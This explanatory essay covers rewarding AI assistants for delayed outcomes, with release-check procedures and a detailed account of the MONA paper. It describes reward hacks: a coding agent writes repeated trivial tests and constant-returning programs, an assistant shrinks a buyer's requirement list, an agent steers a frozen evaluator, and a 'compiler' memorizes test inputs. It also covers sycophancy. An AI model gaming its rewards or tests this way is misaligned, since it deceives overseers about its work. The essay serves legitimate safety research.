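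Users may also react badly to an improvement. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and, according to outside experts, safer for people in distress. Some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. By October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT had told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and the company had set a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Jackson and colleagues' conclusion is conditional on the reward capturing what users want. For personal advice, what users want today may differ from what they will later be glad to have received.

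### A procedure for checking

Before training begins, the company should choose some outcomes that it will never train on, such as the verdicts from its six-week phone calls about washing machines and its records of returned machines. A measurement that is part of the reward is poor evidence for a release, as OpenAI found with thumbs ratings. A measurement also becomes less reliable, though more slowly, when the company uses it to choose between versions. If the company compares 20 equally good versions and picks the one with the best six-week result, luck alone will make that result look about 1.9 standard errors too good. The final check therefore needs buyers whose results weren't used to make the choice.

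It should also keep one small random group of users on a version that predates training on ratings, and another on the previous release. The older version is necessary because the previous release may already have the problem, as GG did. The older version must also stop learning from new data, or it will drift along with the version it is compared with.

Fast updates make these groups more important. A company that updated its assistant every five hours would release about 200 versions before the first six-week result came in, so it couldn't test each one. It could instead freeze one version a month, keep some users on it for six weeks, and compare them with the group on the oldest version. This would reveal cumulative harm and provide a tested version to return to. However, engineers have to maintain old software for these groups, and some users miss out on real improvements. Sigerson and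 colleagues report that platforms usually reserve such groups for the most important changes.

Random audits can give an earlier warning. In the opening example, suppose the company phones 100 randomly chosen satisfied buyers of the new version. It expects 80 to be doing well but will find about 53, with a standard error of 5 points. Showing that the new version lowers the overall share from 55 to 51 percent would take about 2,400 buyers per version. The audit needs far fewer buyers because it tests whether a good rating still predicts that a buyer is doing well as reliably as it used to.

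A drop in that figure doesn't prove harm, however. If 40 percent of the newly satisfied buyers did well instead of 20 percent, the share doing well among all satisfied buyers would still fall from 80 to 62 percent, but the new version would be better overall, with 59 percent doing well. So the audit can justify a pause, but it can't show that the new version is worse. Auditors should sample from all conversations, including those the training system discards, and should read some of them in full.

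The company should refit its index and reward model after each substantial change in behavior. *CharacterFlywheel* shows how quickly a reward model can become outdated. On a batch of interactive conversations from December 2024, the November model predicted people's preferences correctly 54.6 percent of the time, barely better than chance. A version trained with the December data was correct 66.9 percent of the time.

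Refitting the index on pooled data isn't enough. When both groups from the opening example are combined, 63 percent of satisfied buyers and 30 percent of unsatisfied ones do well. The refitted index therefore predicts 59.6 percent for the new version and 46.4 percent for the old one, a 13-point gain when the true result is a 4-point loss. Pooling repairs comparability, because the surrogates now predict outcomes correctly on average, but surrogacy still fails. Fitting each version separately gives the correct figures, 51 percent for the new version and 55 percent for the old, but requires six-week outcomes from both. Even an index fitted only to the new version scores a satisfied rating 23 points above an unsatisfied one, so further training on it would still encourage overstatement. The company also has to change the reward, for example by penalizing claims that the product data don't support.

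Finally, the company should write down which signs will stop a release before it sees the results.

| Sign | Where it appeared |
|---|---|
| Fewer satisfied users turn out to be doing well | The washing-machine example |
| The reward score rises much more than in earlier releases | Version 12 in *CharacterFlywheel* |
| Two measures that usually agree move apart | The same version, at 70.7% and 43.7% |
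| More examples are missing from the training data | Composer's broken tool calls |
| The system attempts less of its job | Composer's falling editing rate |
| A phrase or style suddenly becomes common | "Bye" in the chatbot of Han and colleagues |
| Experienced testers object | GPT-4o |

OpenAI adopted a version of the last rule after its rollback. It committed to blocking launches when indirect measurements or testers' judgments indicate problems such as deception or unreliable behavior, even if A/B tests look good.

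If each of the seven signs appears by chance in 5 percent of harmless releases, independently of the others, about 30 percent of harmless releases will trigger at least one false alarm. The company should therefore pause the release and phone more buyers when a sign appears, and go back to the frozen version if those buyers' outcomes are worse.

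## Choosing between rewarding outcomes and rewarding an overseer's forecast

The washing-machine company can have a buyer rate its assistant after six weeks, or have an expert read each message as the assistant sends it and forecast how useful it will be. The results of Liang and colleagues are evidence against early judgments, because training on them taught an assistant to mislead buyers, and ratings given after a simulated outcome mostly fixed this. But training on outcomes rewards any plan that ends in a good-looking result, including plans the company would have forbidden if it had understood them.

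Suppose the assistant starts every conversation by helping the buyer list what she needs from a washing machine. Six weeks later, the company asks her what share of the list her machine satisfies, and that share is the reward. Machines satisfy 70 percent of a careful list, which includes the doorway, the noise and the running costs, on average. If the assistant instead suggests only "washes clothes", almost any machine satisfies the whole list. The buyer answers honestly after six weeks of use, but her answer is useless as a reward because the assistant set the standard in its first message.

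The two sides disagree mostly about whether a forecast made beforehand or a record made afterwards is easier to corrupt. In the book chapter "Welcome to the Era of Experience", the reinforcement learning pioneers David Silver and Richard Sutton prefer rewards that come from an agent's experience of its environment to rewards based on people's prior judgments. A reply, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, disputes Silver and Sutton's view that they know, at least in outline, how to make such agents obey people or care about people's welfare.

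### Reward hacks that take several steps

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, divides reward hacking into two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action gets a high reward. In multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy gets a high return, and at least two of its steps are each necessary but not sufficient for that return. An assistant that gets a thumbs-up by overstating how quiet a machine is has done single-step reward hacking. The trick with the list takes two steps, because a short list gets no reward until the assistant recommends a machine, and a carelessly chosen machine would score badly against a careful list.

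Multi-step hacks are harder to catch because early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones, and a long plan can lead to situations that no overseer has seen before. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the problem with "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first took the move for a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. The rules of Go settle who has won, so a winning plan is good even if it baffles experts. When the reward is imperfect, a plan that earns a high reward but baffles the overseer could be brilliant or a hack, and she may not be able to tell which.

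### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted reward

The method's full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action a in situation s that maximizes

r(s, a) + E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at later steps and γ is the discount factor. MONA maximizes only

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the non-myopic approval, an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be, made without observing the action's results. Dropping all later rewards is the same as setting γ to zero, so any foresight in the reward has to come from the overseer.

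In the example, neither list receives an immediate reward. Ordinary training (with γ = 1) favors the short list because its later reward is 1.0, compared with 0.7 for the careful list. Under MONA, an expert reads both lists and forecasts how useful each will be, say 0.8 for the careful list and 0.1 for the short one. Training then favors the careful list, even if the expert never suspected that the assistant might exploit the survey.

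Approval is a kind of reward shaping. Unlike potential-based shaping, though, MONA can change which policy is best, because it removes the future rewards that can make a reward hack worthwhile.

Farquhar and colleagues define an agent as having an incentive to control something if it could score higher by controlling it directly. They prove that an ordinary agent choosing an action has an incentive to control every later situation and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the action's immediate result, the immediate reward, and the overseer's approval. A MONA agent therefore gains nothing by preparing a hack for later, but it still gains by making the overseer think too well of its current action.

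The theorem describes what training rewards, but it doesn't guarantee what the trained agent will do. An agent might carry out the first half of a hack because that half happens to earn approval. A model may also have acquired goals elsewhere in its training and pursue hacks to achieve them, a possibility Richard Ngo raised in 2020 as an objection to myopic training.

### An agent that writes its own tests

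The main experiment resembles the buyer's list example. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, read a simple programming problem, wrote ten test cases for it, and then wrote a program that had to pass those tests. Farquhar and colleagues used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. They ran each training method ten times with different random seeds.

A second copy of the model, kept fixed during training, graded the tests. A test scored 1 if its input was valid and its expected answer correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 otherwise. The grader didn't check how much of the problem the tests covered, so ten copies of one easy test could get full marks. The program's reward was the share of the agent's own tests it passed, minus 0.002 per character of code. The reward for writing tests was weighted a tenth as much as the program's reward.

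Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary training also credited the test-writing step with the reward the program earned later.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained agent was clearly hacking. On a problem that required sorting a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, with the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as the input, and a program that returned the input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function, which solves the problem but takes eight more characters and so reduces the reward by 0.016. Later in training, the ordinary agent settled on repeating one test and writing a program that returned a constant.

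The measured reward of the ordinary agent rose throughout, while its score on high-quality held-out tests stayed low. MONA's agent had a lower measured reward and a higher held-out score. The paper plots these scores as curves and doesn't tabulate them. The transcripts show a difference even earlier, after 300 to 400 steps, when a developer watching only the reward curve would not yet have noticed anything wrong. One problem was to write a program that capitalizes the first and last letter of each word. Nine of the ordinary agent's ten tests used a single word and the other used an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences.

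MONA reduced the incentive to write trivial tests, as an example shows. Suppose an agent writes ten varied tests, one of which has a wrong expected answer, and its program passes eight. Without the length penalty, the tests earn 0.1 × 0.93 = 0.093 and the program earns 0.8, for a total of 0.893. Ten copies of a trivial test earn 0.1, and a trivial program that passes them earns 1, for a total of 1.1. Ordinary training therefore gives the trivial tests an advantage of about 0.21. Under MONA, only the reward for the tests counts at the test-writing step, so the advantage shrinks to 0.1 − 0.093 = 0.007.

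But the advantage remains, because easy tests are also easier to get right. The approval in this experiment gave the agent no reason to write thorough tests, so the MONA agent's better tests probably come partly from the model's original tendencies. An overseer who rewarded coverage would give better guidance. The set-up was also artificial in that the researchers told Gemini, which was already good at such problems, to act as a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions so that training could improve it. They acknowledge that this affects what the agent tries and learns.

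In the other two environments, a loan-decision task and a small grid world, agents also learned to defeat the oversight under ordinary training but not under MONA.

### Forecasts with errors and forecasts that use the outcome

An overseer's forecasts will often be wrong. In the grid world, Farquhar and colleagues built a perfect forecast from the value function of a policy that did the task as intended, then added random noise. With more noise, the fully myopic agent did the task less reliably. Letting the agent plan several steps ahead restored its performance, and even with a lot of noise, it did well without hacking at some planning horizon.

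This is encouraging, but the researchers could find the right horizon only because they knew what the hack looked like and how many steps it took. An overseer who doesn't know this has to guess conservatively. The errors in the approval were also random, whereas a real overseer may consistently overrate one kind of action, which training would then reinforce. Agents trained with very noisy approval were worse at avoiding the hack than agents trained with none, though those without approval needed a longer horizon to do the task at all.

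A longer horizon does not always bring more reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points, while an agent that looks two steps ahead loses 91.

In the loan task, MONA's benefit disappeared completely when the researchers replaced the overseer's forecast with an actual result. A frozen model finished the task from wherever the agent had left it, and the reward it earned served as the approval. Training was still myopic, but multi-step hacking came back because the agent learned to steer the frozen model toward the rewarded result. The approval therefore has to depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, rather than on how it turned out. Otherwise, the agent can again be rewarded for plans that nobody understands.

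### The price of MONA and what it doesn't fix

MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, because a chatbot can flatter a user within a single reply. In their coding task, the agent could also write a program that checks for each known test input and returns the stored answer. They argue that such hacks are usually easier to detect if developers make each step small enough for an overseer to judge accurately. For the shopping assistant, an expert would probably need to approve each message separately, because twenty messages judged together can still contain a long plan.

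A second drawback of MONA is that it can reduce performance. If the forecasts equal the true values under the best policy, MONA finds a best policy. If they equal the values under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert. These theorems assume perfect training, and few overseers can supply such forecasts. An overseer who would have rated Move 37 poorly would have trained AlphaGo not to play it. Performance suffers most when the measured reward is right and people's intuitions are poor.

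For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. They advised developers to start by monitoring for hacks and patching the reward. They suggested considering MONA for later systems whose hacks people can't detect, or sooner in settings where even rare disguised failures would be intolerable. They compared training against a weak monitor to using weak antibiotics, because the first selects for hacks the monitor misses and the second for bacteria the drug doesn't kill.

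### Evidence from 2026

There is little follow-up work on MONA itself. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, returned to the grid world and replaced the perfect forecast with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimated the probabilities that an action was part of intended behavior and that it was part of a hack, and the approval was the first probability minus the second.

| | Hacked the reward | Did the task as intended |
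|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect forecast | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned forecast | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, so they confirm the original results but are not a new replication. The learned forecast had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most settings only once, so the 11.9 percent is weak evidence that learned forecasts are useless. The 0 percent is equally weak evidence that they are safe because, as Heath points out, an agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack it.

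*SWE-Marathon* (2026), which tests coding agents on tasks that take hours, provides better evidence on whether agents attempt long hacks. In 15 of the 20 audited tasks, at least one run included an attempted hack, and several attempts took more than 30 steps. Attempts used only 5 to 45 percent as many tokens as honest work on the same task. None earned any reward, which suggests that careful test design was still enough to keep hacks from succeeding on this benchmark.

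*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a training run that followed the detect-and-patch approach. An automatic grader set the reward to zero whenever it confirmed a hack, and confirmed hacks stayed below 2 percent of attempts throughout. That figure excludes hacks the grader missed, which are the ones MONA is meant to prevent.

### Does simulated hindsight break MONA's rule?

MONA forbids basing approval on the observed consequences of an action. The method of Liang and colleagues shows an evaluator simulated consequences. Neither paper settles whether this breaks MONA's rule, so any answer has to be inferred from their definitions.

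Farquhar and colleagues say that approval should above all avoid using the actual outcome of an agent's behavior in the world. Read literally, this rule allows the hindsight value. That value is an average of EU(s, z), where the simulator supplies the state of the world s, so it involves no real outcome. An assistant therefore can't gain from any feature of the world that the simulator leaves out. If real buyers give better verdicts after receiving a voucher but simulated buyers don't, training won't teach the assistant to send vouchers.

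The rule is meant to reward only actions whose usefulness the overseer can see in advance, and simulated hindsight doesn't ensure that. The assistant gets a high rating for changing the buyer's state of mind, z, in any way that leads to a good simulated result, whether or not the evaluator understands how. This has the same structure as the loan experiment, with the simulated buyer in place of the frozen model. Farquhar and colleagues cite that experiment as a concrete failure of hindsight feedback. They rank ways of constructing approval by safety, and place both kinds of simulated outcome below forecasts and just above ordinary reinforcement learning.

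So simulated hindsight probably satisfies the wording of the rule but defeats its purpose. This matters more as the simulation gets longer. There is little room for a hidden plan when the simulator reveals one checkable fact about one purchase, but there would be plenty of room in a simulated year of a software project.

The company could instead use real outcomes to teach the overseer. An expert who reads last quarter's returns may learn that customers often return machines when nobody measured the doorway, and then approve messages that ask for measurements. The assistant's reward still depends on a forecast that a person understands. But if the company automatically refits a forecasting model to the verdicts from the assistant's latest conversations, the model will learn to approve short lists because they correlate with good verdicts.

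### Matching the method to the problem

The table compares this approach with the methods from earlier sections. Each cell gives the conditions under which an option works well.

| Option | How long is the delay? | How many outcomes arrive? | Can the system influence the judgment or the record? | Can overseers forecast well? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the outcome | Short enough to hold up the decision | Enough to compare versions | Not the final record | Not needed |
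| Surrogate index | Months or years | Many in old data, few from the new version | Not the surrogates, or only slightly | Not needed if old data still apply |
| Progressive feedback | Long, with informative partial results | A steady stream | Not the early signals, or only slightly | Not needed if new cases resemble old ones |
| Hindsight rating | Short enough to remember the advice, or easy to simulate | Enough to check the ratings | First impressions, but not the facts revealed later | Poorly beforehand, but they judge results well |
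| Non-myopic approval | Any length | Few or none | The later record, but not the forecast | Yes, one step at a time |

**A shopping assistant** gets thousands of verdicts, each after about six weeks. Hindsight ratings based on factual questions are its best training reward, because it can easily influence a buyer's first impression but not facts such as the width of her doorway. A surrogate index can give an early estimate of a new version's performance. The company should still wait for the verdicts of a held-out group before it trusts either measure. MONA alone would be a poor choice because it guards against multi-step strategies, and the assistant can overstate a machine's qualities in a single message. But an expert's forecast is the right reward for any step in which the assistant helps set the standard, such as writing the buyer's list.

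For a coding agent, test results arrive within minutes and in huge numbers, but they are also surrogates. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks with visible tests of single features and hidden tests that combined them. For a database, the visible tests checked joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test might require both in one query. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden scores tended to grow with program size, and for programs of more than 25,000 lines it reached 100 percentage points in the worst case.

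Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, but that term is too broad. An agent that tries and fails to make two features work together, without cheating, produces the same gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, as expected if many failures were honest mistakes. Other cases were clearly deliberate exploits, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs. MONA would not prevent that exploit if the agent wrote the program in one step. The developer can wait the few extra minutes for hidden tests that combine features, and keep another set of tests out of training entirely. If the agent also writes tests, an overseer should judge their coverage, and the test-writing step should receive none of the program's later reward.

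A research agent may wait years to learn whether an idea was good, and it will see only a few such outcomes. It also runs the experiments and writes up the results, so it can heavily influence the record. Heath argues that in automated science, rewarding significant results encourages false discoveries, while rewarding only compliance with a plan fixed in advance may be too restrictive to allow any discoveries. Non-myopic approval is the best fit for most of this work, because an expert can judge whether an experiment would distinguish between two hypotheses before anyone knows the result. Rewarding outcomes is better for problems like proving a stated theorem, where a computer can check the finished proof. The record is then hard to fake, as it is in Go, and relying on an overseer's forecast would mainly keep the agent from finding good steps that experts don't expect, like AlphaGo's Move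 37.
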